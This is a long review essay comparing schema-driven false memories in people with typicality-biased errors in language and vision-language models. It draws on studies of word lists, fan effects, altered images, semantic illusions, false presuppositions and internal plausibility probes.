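| 0.60 | Unclear | 21% | 11% |
| 0.05 | Unclear | 0.7% | 68% |
| 0.60 | Clear | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | Clear | 0.3% | 10% |

If this account is right, acceptance of false claims should rise with typicality. The effect should shrink when the record is clear, and here it fell from about 20 percentage points to less than three. People or models should also wrongly reject surprising truths, which happened here 68 percent of the time when the record was unclear. These rejections help rule out plain gullibility, since someone who believed everything would accept surprising truths too.

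The calculation holds d′ fixed across typical and unusual claims, so it describes only a change in the criterion. But Stangor and McMillan found that people's sensitivity is also higher for unexpected information. Explaining that requires a theory of why some memories are less noisy than others.

### Memory as compression

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, ask what a memory system with limited space should keep. They borrow the mathematics of lossy compression, which is how a computer shrinks a photograph by discarding detail. The best method minimises

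distortion + k × storage

where distortion is how far the rebuilt version differs from the original, and a larger k means that storage costs more. A system that has learned what its world usually looks like can save a lot of space. It stores a few summary values, such as "a list of words about sleep", and fills in the rest from general knowledge when it needs the memory. Whatever it fills in will be typical.

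Nagy and colleagues used variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They trained one on 40-word excerpts from Wikipedia, ignoring word order, and then gave it DRM lists, in which every word is related to a missing word called the critical lure. The rebuilt lists contained the lure about as often as the words that had really been there. Nagy and colleagues then imitated forgetting by increasing the compression. The network reproduced fewer of the real words, while the lures became more frequent at first and disappeared only under extreme compression. In people, too, false memories of lures outlast memories of the real words.

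The match depends partly on tuning, because the theory doesn't say how much compression corresponds to a week's delay. The network also cannot reproduce the effects of word order or of how deeply people think about the words. But the same principle also worked for chess. A network rebuilt real positions more accurately the more games it had trained on, but improved much less on shuffled boards. Human chess players show the same pattern.

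*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) combines a network that records each event after a single exposure with a variational autoencoder that learns the general structure of events from replays of those recordings. In the fuller version, the model stores the predictable parts of an event only as concepts and keeps detail where its prediction was wrong.

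Spens and Burgess gave the trained autoencoder unusually close and unusually wide views of scenes. It rebuilt the close views as wider and the wide views as closer, a pattern Lin and colleagues found in people. On DRM lists, the fuller model recalled the lure more often when the list was longer, as people do.

This model also offers a reason why people remember unexpected things better. If the system stores surprises in detail, the memory of a skull in an office is less noisy than the memory of a desk. A visitor who noticed the skull should then not reject it later, which weakens the prediction that people reject surprising truths. The prediction applies best when the evidence for a surprising truth is no better than the evidence for an ordinary one.

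Simulations like these show that compression is enough to produce the errors, but not that it does so in people. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* adds some evidence from people. It estimated how much information compression would discard from each image in a set, and linked greater loss to more false alarms on similar pictures. But a picture can resemble a studied image without being typical of a category.

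*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* applies the idea to stories, using a language model to rebuild them. In one story, Jane overslept on the first day of a new job and arrived an hour late. In the version rebuilt from a compressed gist alone, she missed her alarm, had trouble finding the office building and got lost. Jane doesn't get lost in the original, but getting lost is the kind of thing that happens to people who are late on their first day.

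### What could supply a prior in a language model

Next-word training gives a language model something that can act as a prior. A model scores best in training when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation follows. Suppose 60 percent of the texts about fire alarms in comparable buildings describe monthly tests and 5 percent describe daily ones. For a building it has no other information about, the model does best by giving these continuations probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05. Reporting bias can make these frequencies in text differ from frequencies in the world.

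The way the software chooses words can then exaggerate the lean toward the typical. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, it will write "every day" for about one building in 20. If it always picks the most probable continuation, it will write "every month" for all of them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument that training leads to false statements, even when every training text is true. They start from the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability is above a certain threshold. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

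error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small. Ordinary training also tends to make δ small. If nothing in the training text reveals a birthday, the misclassification rate is high, and the model will produce wrong dates. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least 20 percent wrong.

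The argument explains why a false answer has the right form, such as a date for a birthday question, but not why common answers would be more likely than rare ones. The birthday case assumes that every date is equally likely to be correct, so no wrong date is more typical than another. A graded lean toward the typical also requires some values to be more common than others, as with the fire alarms.

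False statements in the training text are a separate source of error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of this theory, a "fact" is anything that belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from, so a popular myth counts as a fact.

Developers also reward guessing when they compare models by accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most popular tests give no points for "I don't know". A model that guesses "every month" with a 60 percent chance of being right averages 0.6 points, while a model that abstains gets zero. When evidence is thin, the most probable answer is usually the typical one, so this scoring favours typical guesses. If each wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, so abstaining would score better.

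### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human raters may add another push. After the initial training, developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model toward the answers they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, and that this makes models less varied. They describe the reward that a rater in effect gives an answer as

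reward = true usefulness + α × log P(answer)

where P is the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, gives the answer. A positive α means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

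Training on such preferences changes the model's probabilities in a predictable way. Among equally useful answers, the ideal result is

P after training ∝ P before training ^ γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. If γ is 2, an answer that was 12 times as probable as another becomes 144 times as probable. Evidence in Bayes' rule shifts both claims equally in log-odds and leaves the gap alone, whereas this process stretches the gap between their log-probabilities.

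Because the pairs had equal correctness ratings, the finding doesn't show that raters choose a typical falsehood over a surprising truth, only what they do when accuracy is tied. The measure of typicality is a model's own probability, which may also partly reflect clear writing. Not every kind of further training narrows a model's output, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on example answers can end up too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data.

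### Is a language model really Bayesian?

Training can give a model a prior without making it combine that prior with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how models learn from examples in a prompt. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner watches some coin flips and puts the chance of heads at 30 percent. If she imagines further flips, drawn from her own predictions, and updates on them, her estimate may go up or down, but on average it must stay at 30 percent because imagined flips contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In three experiments, they found that language models violated this property and that the models' uncertainty did not fall with more data as it should. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian in these models.

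A model could still lean toward the typical without following the rule exactly, and people may not follow it exactly either. The bigger gap in the analogy is that general knowledge helps people because their memory of an office blurs, whereas a model can process the exact words of a document in its prompt again for every token it writes. If the test log plainly shows no tests between March and September, a Bayesian reader should give the claim of monthly testing almost no probability. A model that repeats the claim anyway must be losing or underweighting evidence that is still in its prompt, and neither formula explains why. Experiments that alter documents can measure how often this happens.

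## Do models misremember what they have just been shown?

When a list of words about sleep leaves out "sleep" itself, language models seldom report having read that word, though people usually do. Models do much worse with altered pictures of familiar things. In a 2025 experiment, most models shown a picture of a bird with three legs answered that it had two.

### Word lists

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) ran the DRM word-list procedure on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model read 120 words from eight lists and then labelled 48 test words as old or new. Half of the test words came from the lists. The rest included the eight critical lures, which are words closely related to those on the lists but missing from them.

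GPT-4.1 recognised every word it had been shown, but it also wrongly recognised 11.4 percent of the critical lures, compared with 5.3 percent of other unshown words. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, also recognised every shown word but rejected every lure.

GPT-4.1's errors go in the same direction as people's, but the effect is much smaller, so Cao and colleagues are only partly right to call them highly consistent with the human effect. Roediger and McDermott's participants could not tell the lures from the words they had heard, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted all the studied words and rejected almost nine lures in ten.

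Each test had eight lures, so 11.4 percent is about one per test. The small models' perfect scores are weak evidence too, because each model took the test only once per condition. A model that accepted lures at GPT-4.1's rate would reject all eight more than a third of the time.

Another problem is that Cao and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment. A model that has learned from psychology papers might accept "sleep" because human participants do. But these lists have been famous since 1995, so a model might equally have learned to reject "sleep" as the trick word. New lists and a plain request to check which words appeared would avoid both problems.

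All three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what today's best models would do. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three, was the only one to accept any lures, so these results are no evidence that stronger models make fewer of these errors.

### Why a list in the prompt should be easy to remember

People forget the exact words of a list sooner than its general theme. A model still has every word in its context when it is tested. A process called attention compares the word the model is processing with each earlier word and draws most on the ones that match best. When that word is "sleep", there is an exact match if it was on the list and only looser matches, such as "snooze" and "nap", if it wasn't.

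Researchers have also found components in language models, called induction heads, that find an earlier passage matching the current words and copy what came next. Under the Bayesian account, prior knowledge should have little influence when the record is this clear. Some of GPT-4.1's tests came after a set of arithmetic problems, which would keep a person from rehearsing the list, but the model still recognised every studied word.

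Systems that compare words by meaning are much more likely to accept the lures. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many chatbots use one to search for relevant documents. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, put 24 DRM lists through an embedding model and counted a word as remembered if its similarity score was above a threshold. They set the threshold high enough that no unrelated word passed, but 14 of the 24 critical lures (58.3 percent) still did.

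This is close to the rate of about 55 percent at which people recalled the lure in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. Barman and colleagues emphasise the match and say that they tuned nothing to get it. But a similarity threshold is more like a recognition test than a recall test, and in the recognition test people accepted 81 percent of the lures. The model's rate also depends on the threshold. A word's embedding is identical to its own stored copy, so a system that accepted only exact matches would reject every lure. Document search can't require exact matches, because a question rarely repeats the wording of the passage that answers it.

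A chatbot can therefore remember the text in its prompt well and still work from the wrong text if the search step fetched a passage that was merely related.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A model may not use a text well even when the exact wording is in its context. In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 many similar facts and asked about new combinations of their parts.

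The experiment is based on the fan effect, which the psychologist John Anderson described in 1974. The more facts people learn about a person or place, the longer they take to recognise any one of them. The number of facts is called the fan. If someone learns that the lawyer is in the park, the church and the bank, the lawyer has a fan of three.

GPT-4.1 read 980 facts that each placed an object in a location. The objects and locations had made-up names, and each name appeared in one to 20 facts. The model then answered 1,960 questions about whether a given object was in a given location. Half of the questions were about facts it had read, and half paired names it had seen only in other combinations. The researchers did this five times with new names.

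They also used the model's probabilities to measure how strongly it leaned toward "old":

evidence = log [P(old) / P(new)]

A score above zero counts as "old".

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| New pairings accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Average evidence for studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average evidence for new pairings | −4.7 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 kept recognising the real facts but increasingly accepted false ones made from the same parts. In signal detection terms, the percentages imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.8 to 2.2 and the criterion (c) moved from about −0.5 to −1.2, a strong shift toward answering "old". As with the human word lists, that shift could mean that the model required less evidence or that the new pairings resembled the studied material more closely.

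False alarms also rose during the test, from 12.7 percent in the first 280 questions to 64.9 percent in the last 280. The model answered all the questions in one continuous context, so each question added another mention of the names. A model may face the same difficulty in a long file of similar records.

The figure for a fan of 20 should be read with some caution. There were 20 objects and 20 locations at that level, so 400 studied facts would use up every pairing and leave no new ones from the same set to use as false items. But false alarms had already begun to rise at a fan of three, so the overall finding does not depend on the highest level.

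People show a similar pattern over a smaller range. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, which Cao and colleagues use for comparison, false alarms rose from 9 percent at a fan of one to 22 percent at a fan of four. Global matching models predict this because a new pairing's total similarity is higher when its parts have appeared in more facts.

The experiment shows an effect of familiarity rather than typicality. The model accepted a false pairing because it had seen both names many times. General knowledge cannot explain the error, since nobody has a schema for where a made-up object belongs.

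Suppose a building manager's safety file mentions the east stairwell and smoke detectors on almost every page. A model might accept a false statement that the east stairwell has a smoke detector because both phrases are common in the file. It might also accept a false statement about monthly alarm tests, even if the word "monthly" appears nowhere else, because buildings often test their alarms monthly. These two effects are easy to confuse because documents often mention typical things, so an experiment on typicality needs to keep the number of mentions equal.

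### Altered pictures of familiar things

Typicality should matter more when the record is harder to read or the prior is stronger, and both can be true of pictures. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, first converts a picture into numbers that its language component can process. If the picture shows a dog, the model also has a very strong prior about the number of legs.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by making small changes to familiar images. For example, they used an image generator to add a fifth leg to 68 mammals and a third leg to 23 birds. They then asked five leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

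| Image | Change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other features | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

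The models also answered yes-or-no questions about optical illusions and got 50.9 percent right, about the same as guessing. Their average was 17.05 percent with the illusions included and about 11 percent without them.

About three-quarters of the answers (75.7 percent) would have been right for the normal image or, in the grids, for the surrounding pattern. Poor counting alone would not skew the answers this way. A model that often miscounted by one would sometimes report four legs on a five-legged dog, but it would also sometimes report six, and it would be right more than 2 percent of the time.

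The models also judged false statements true when asked directly. For example, one question about a picture of a five-legged animal was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across all the subjects, the models answered such questions correctly every time for normal images but only 25.1 percent of the time for altered ones. That is a hit rate of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 75 percent.

### Expectation or poor eyesight?

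Before altering the images, Vo and colleagues asked the models the same kinds of question about normal ones, and the models scored 100 percent. This shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count the legs in a picture, since a model can give the right number for a normal dog without counting.

Better evidence comes from removing the background, which raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of answers that matched the normal image or pattern from 76 to 35 percent. The background had apparently been prompting the usual answer. But correct answers rose by only 21 points while usual answers fell by 41, so other wrong answers must have risen by about 20. The models often couldn't find the right number even without the background, so both expectation and poor perception seem to have contributed to the errors.

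Two further results suggest that expectation matters. Writing the subject's name on the altered image, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes, lowered counting accuracy by another two to six points. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing components, it classified 95.3 percent of the leg-counting images correctly. Unless the classifier was picking up traces of the editing, the information about the extra leg had reached the models, even though their answers did not reflect it.

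In the patterned grids, the number of dots or tally marks increased toward the middle, except in one cell. No model could know the grids from training, but 43 percent of the answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. So a model can fill in what it expects from a pattern it has only just seen, without a stored schema.

In these experiments, models err toward the normal answer, but the results don't show that errors increase with typicality. Vo and colleagues chose subjects ranging from very popular to entirely new, and accuracy did not rise steadily along that range. The models did about as badly on game boards as on animals. Since counting the rows of a board is a different task from counting legs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prior's strength. A better test would use the same drawing of an animal with five legs and vary only how strongly people expect it to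 have four.

Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. Longer reasoning helped up to a point, with accuracy on some of the questions peaking at around 40 percent and then declining. One model, o4-mini, could also run code to crop and enlarge the pictures, but it did so on fewer than a third of the questions, and its score rose only from 23 to 25 percent. People working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

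### Missing objects and the edges of pictures

In the office experiment, people remembered books that weren't there. A similar test for a model is to remove a common object from a picture and ask about that object. According to Vo and colleagues, Ye-Bin and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that vision-language models often said the missing object was there.

Those errors could reflect knowledge of what belongs in a scene or a simpler association between objects that often appear together. Yes-or-no questions can also bias a model toward yes. To measure the effect of expectation, researchers need to compare these false alarms with answers about unexpected objects that are also absent. If expectation causes the errors, a model that wrongly reports a keyboard on a desk should be much less likely to report a saddle.

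No one appears to have directly tested vision-language models for boundary extension, the tendency to remember more of a scene than a picture showed. The closest result is from Spens and Burgess, whose simulated memory rebuilt close views as wider and wide views as closer. Their network had to reconstruct the picture from a compressed version, whereas a chatbot usually still has the original in its context. A fair test could have one copy of a model describe a picture and another copy, given only the description, judge how wide the view was.

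### What newer models get wrong

Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in the summer of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still weak at vision.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer four related versions of a question correctly on every try, they averaged 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

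Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on ordinary pictures. Visual errors also don't always come from expectations. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model might get this wrong because it expects coffee to steam, or because it overlooks a mug.

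*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used visual puzzles where expectations are less likely to help or mislead, such as counting the loops in a tangle. In these July 2026 tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent of them, compared with an average of 96.1 percent for three people. These failures of perception matter for schema-consistent errors because, if a model gets little reliable information from a picture, the usual number of legs may be its best guess. It is unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still give that answer for altered animals.

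### Agents that ignore their notes

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, can save notes and put them back into its prompt later. These notes may conflict with what the model learned in training. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) include such conflicts in a study of what they call false memory.

They use the term more broadly than psychologists do, to cover any stored experience that misleads an agent in a new situation, including a lesson that worked in one setting but fails in another. The cases closest to schema-consistent errors are those where the agent's notes are right but it follows its prior knowledge instead.

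In one test, Tran and colleagues gave a small Llama model six examples from a project that broke with convention by giving older versions of its software higher numbers. They then asked whether the higher-numbered of two versions was newer or older, and the correct answer was "older". In a programming example, the stored examples used the function unary_union, but the model went back to cascaded_union, which it had previously favoured.

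In both cases, as with the word lists, the model had the right information in its prompt. However, the prior was stronger, and the six version examples only implied the unusual rule. The Bayesian account predicts fewer errors if the prompt explicitly states that higher numbers mean older versions, because that would be a clearer record.

Tran and colleagues mainly wanted to detect these errors before the model answered. Their method compares the model's internal state after a new question with its state after the questions in its notes. It then checks whether the difference points toward the wrong answer. They scored the method by the probability that it would rank an error above a correct case, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.76 on the version-number test and 0.72 on the programming tests. The model's confidence in its answer scored 0.59 and 0.45, so low confidence was a poor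 warning sign.

These scores measure detection, not how often agents ignore their notes. In the programming tests, the researchers wrote some questions to provoke errors and kept a balance between errors and correct answers, so the error rate there would not reflect how often errors occur naturally either. The main experiments also used prompts with stored examples rather than agents working over a long period.

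In the programming tests, adding more stored examples made the model follow its notes more often, as one would expect if each example counted as further evidence. But in a test on maths problems where the notes contained a misleading pattern, more examples also made the model follow that pattern more often.

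## Why do people and models miss a wrong word that nearly fits?

When psychologists ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", even when they know that Noah took the animals in the biblical story. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this error in 1981 and called it a semantic illusion, which means failing to notice a wrong word because it is close in meaning to the right one.

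Erickson and Mattson told people to say "wrong" if a question contained a mistake. They also checked that people knew the facts, so the errors weren't due to ignorance. People missed a wrong word more often when it was closer in meaning to the right one. For example, in a question about the comic strip that features Snoopy, people are more likely to miss "cat" in place of "dog" than "mouse" in place of "dog". Researchers call the wrong word a strong impostor if its meaning is close to the right word's, and a weak impostor if it isn't.

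### Partial matching and its rivals

The usual explanation is partial matching, which Lynne Reder and Gayle Kusbit put forward in 1991. People compare the words of a question with what they remember and accept a match that is good enough. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although it was Noah who took them. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who take orders from God, and both have a famous story involving water. "Moses" therefore fits well enough, unlike "Nixon", for people to recall the ark story and answer from it.

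Accepting near matches is usually sensible, because speakers often pick a slightly wrong word and a listener who insisted on an exact match would keep interrupting.

People miss "Moses" more often than "Nixon", so they aren't simply ignoring the name because the question is about numbers. They might notice the mistake and politely answer the question the speaker meant to ask, though this is less likely when the experimenter has told them to report mistakes. Or they might know the fact but fail to recall it at that moment. This is harder to rule out, because a similar name might also make the right one harder to recall.

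Partial matching, like global matching in false recognition, makes acceptance rise with similarity. But similarity to the right word differs from typicality. People miss "Moses" because he resembles Noah, not because he usually appears on arks. A strong impostor also tends to suit the genre better than a weak one, because readers expect a biblical name in a question about the ark. Comparing strong and weak impostors therefore can't show whether similarity or typicality matters.

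### Trick questions for language models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models on 50 new semantic illusions. Research assistants wrote the questions so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona.

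If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without objecting, the researchers started a new session and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model got this right. The most capable version of GPT-3 fell for 72 percent of the illusions and caught 18 percent of the errors. People fell for 64 percent and caught 26 percent. The researchers asked only the models follow-up questions, so the human figure may include people who thought the church was in Madrid.

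Smaller and older models fell for fewer illusions, but only because they often misinterpreted the question or lacked the relevant facts. The chat models after GPT-3 did far better. Without writing out any reasoning first, ChatGPT-3.5 detected 74 percent of the errors and GPT-4 detected 88 percent. Hagendorff and colleagues thought ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about the same size as GPT-3, which would mean that further training, not size, made the difference. But OpenAI had published too little about that training to confirm this.

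Adding the instruction to "check the question for invalid assumptions" to the prompt also helped GPT-3, which then detected 54 percent of the errors, three times as many as before. With ten or more solved examples in the prompt, it detected over 64 percent. However, every example and test question contained an error, so GPT-3 may only have become more likely to reject any question, valid or not.

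Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, included valid questions and varied how close the wrong word was to the right one. They took 54 trivia questions from an earlier study of people, each in three versions, and ran them 1,000 times on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a small open model. As in the human experiments, they told the models to answer each question, or to say "wrong" if it contained an error.

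| Version of the question | Example | ChatGPT said "wrong" | Vicuna said "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | dog | 0% | 0.2% |
| Strong impostor | cat | 13% | 2.2% |
| Weak impostor | mouse | 17% | 1.7% |

ChatGPT let through 87 percent of the strong impostors and 83 percent of the weak ones. Cai and colleagues concluded that it shared the human tendency to miss strong impostors more often. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap was only four percentage points and was no longer statistically significant once they left out the example questions that had appeared in published papers. Vicuna objected so rarely that its results can't show whether the strength of the impostor mattered.

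ChatGPT's detection rate was 74 percent in one study and no more than 17 percent in the other. The studies used different questions and different versions of ChatGPT. The instructions may also have mattered, because a model that rarely replies "wrong" might still correct a mistake in an ordinary answer. ChatGPT never replied "wrong" to a valid question, which is consistent with a very strict criterion for objecting.

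These older experiments show that a model could miss an error about a fact it had learned, but they don't show how often the best models of late 2026 do so.

### False assumptions in political questions

The question about the ark takes for granted that Moses was there without stating it, which linguists call a presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites evidence that people process presuppositions faster and less critically than direct statements. People also accept plausible presuppositions more easily. If a stranger mentions taking their penguin to the vet, listeners may well wonder whether the stranger has a penguin, but few would wonder the same about a dog.

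Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which falsely presupposed that a leading politician had done something at another party's conference. In half of the questions the activity was likely at a conference, such as giving a speech, and in the other half it was unlikely, such as singing karaoke or performing a magic show. The wording was otherwise almost the same. The researchers asked three models each question three times and sorted the answers by hand, according to whether they accepted the presupposition, rejected it or were too vague to tell.

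| | Likely activity | Unlikely activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepted | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o rejected | 73.7% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3 8B accepted | 57.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 8B rejected | 11.4% | 19.7% |

The third model, Mistral 7B, accepted 91.5 percent of the presuppositions, and the type of activity made little difference.

This experiment comes close to testing whether models accept false claims more often when the claims are more typical. All the presuppositions were false, and the experiment measured whether the model used them in its answer. GPT-4o accepted the typical ones more often by 16 percentage points, and Llama by 15. But a likely activity multiplied GPT-4o's odds of accepting the falsehood by about 12, and Llama's by only 1.8. GPT-4o, the better model, therefore accepted far fewer falsehoods overall, but those it accepted were much more concentrated among the typical ones.

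GPT-4o also accepted more falsehoods when the parties were politically close. It accepted 19.6 percent when a politician from the Left Party was falsely said to have appeared at a conference of the centre-left SPD, or the reverse. For the centre-right CDU and the far-right AfD, the figure was 4.1 percent. Llama's acceptance rate did not depend significantly on the parties.

A Bayesian reader would show a similar pattern. The model has no record of everyone who attended a conference, so it must rely partly on what is likely, and a guest speech is more likely than a magic show. The errors are understandable, but a careful answer would still have expressed doubt about the speech.

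The researchers decided which activities were likely without collecting independent ratings, and they used only two levels of likelihood, so the experiment can't show a gradual rise. They also included no true presuppositions, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o applied a looser criterion to typical claims or was less sensitive to their truth.

### Possible, typical and related endings

A model's answers to questions depend on how its developer trained it to behave in conversation. Researchers can study the model before that training by looking at the probabilities a base model gives to sentences. Michaelov and colleagues did this with sentences that differ in one word. For example, they compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with a version ending in "brake", which is impossible but uses a word related to cars.

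The test used 154 English sentence pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs, all from earlier studies of human reading. The paper's text gives 35 models, but its English results list 40. The table shows how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The examples all complete the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…"

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Models preferred the possible one |
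|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 96–100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

Typicality matters. "Doctor" and "patient" are both possible endings related to the topic, but models did worse against the impossible ending "medication" when the possible ending was the less typical "patient". Relatedness matters even more in the bottom two rows, where changing the impossible ending from "stamp" to "medication" took every model from well above chance to below it. On the equivalent Mandarin pairs, scores ranged from 22 to 50 percent.

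Typical words also tend to be common and related to the topic, so Michaelov and colleagues ran a regression on the English pairs to separate these influences. They measured typicality with plausibility ratings from the earlier study. The more plausible people had rated an impossible sentence, the more likely models were to prefer it to the possible one, even after the analysis accounted for relatedness and word frequency. This is good evidence that typicality has a graded effect on probability. Relatedness and word frequency also had effects.

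Larger models were not reliably better on the hardest pairs. Google's Gemma 2 models chose the possible ending only 17 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 41 percent for the older Gemma models. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. Early in training, the 6.9-billion-parameter version chose the possible ending in 42 percent of the hardest pairs, such as "guest" over "medication". By the end of training, this had fallen to 28 percent, while its score on pairs like "doctor" and "stamp" had risen from 69 to 99 percent. The model apparently learned which words belong with a topic faster than it learned what the things they name can do.

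In all the impossible sentences, an object did something only a person or animal can do. Such a sentence can also look like the start of a sensible one, as when "discovered by the medication" continues with "company". The researchers put a full stop after the last word to reduce this problem, since a model that gives "company" a high probability will give the full stop a low one. People in the study that supplied the English sentences had also rated the impossible ones as clearly less plausible.

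### Why a sentence's probability is not a verdict on its truth

Ranking "medication" above "guest" is not evidence that a model treats medications as able to discover a cure. Suppose it gives "doctor" a probability of 0.08, "medication" 0.0004 and "guest" 0.0002. It fails the test because it ranks the impossible ending, "medication", above the possible one, "guest". But it would hardly ever write either word, and the ranking may only reflect that texts about diseases mention medications more often than guests.

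A sentence's probability also depends on its wording. Long sentences and sentences with rare words get low probabilities even if they are true. If people can express a fact in 20 ways, its probability is split among 20 sentences, so each one can be less probable than a false slogan that is always worded the same way. Novels, jokes and popular myths also make some false sentences probable.

Researchers can remove some of these influences by dividing a claim's probability by that of its negation. But this ratio partly measures what people argue about, because people usually deny things only when someone might believe them. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a common sentence because of the myth it denies, while hardly anyone asserts or denies that a brake gave a car a parking ticket.

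Asking the model whether a brake can issue a parking ticket measures its judgement instead. In training text, the answer to a question depends far more on the facts. Michaelov and colleagues chose not to ask such questions because they wanted to know how far knowledge of the world affects prediction. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot would call the same falsehood true.

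### Plausibility inside the model

A model's internal states can contain information that its sentence probabilities obscure. Lepori and colleagues looked for this information with pairs of sentences that differ in how plausible they are, such as baking a cake in an oven and baking one in a freezer. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the full stop of each sentence. Subtracting one list from the other and averaging over many pairs gives a direction, which is a pattern of differences between more and less plausible events. They could then score a new sentence by how far its internal state lies along that direction:

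score = internal state · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

They tried this on the hard pairs that had misled the models' probabilities. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions reliably gave the possible sentence the better score. They also worked on pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where both sentences contain the same words and relatedness is no help. (In their terms, the impossible sentences in both sets are "inconceivable", because an object can't take the role the verb requires.)

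The directions also matched differences in degree. The researchers used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared these predictions with predictions based on sentence probability. These examples are from Gemma 2 9B, which scored lowest on the English hard pairs in the study by Michaelov and colleagues.

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
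|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Sentence probabilities barely distinguish five hours from five years, but the internal directions do. This comparison somewhat favours the directions, because the researchers fitted the predictions to people's answers using three numbers per sentence from the directions but only one from sentence probability. However, other sets of three numbers from the same internal states predicted people's answers less well than these directions did.

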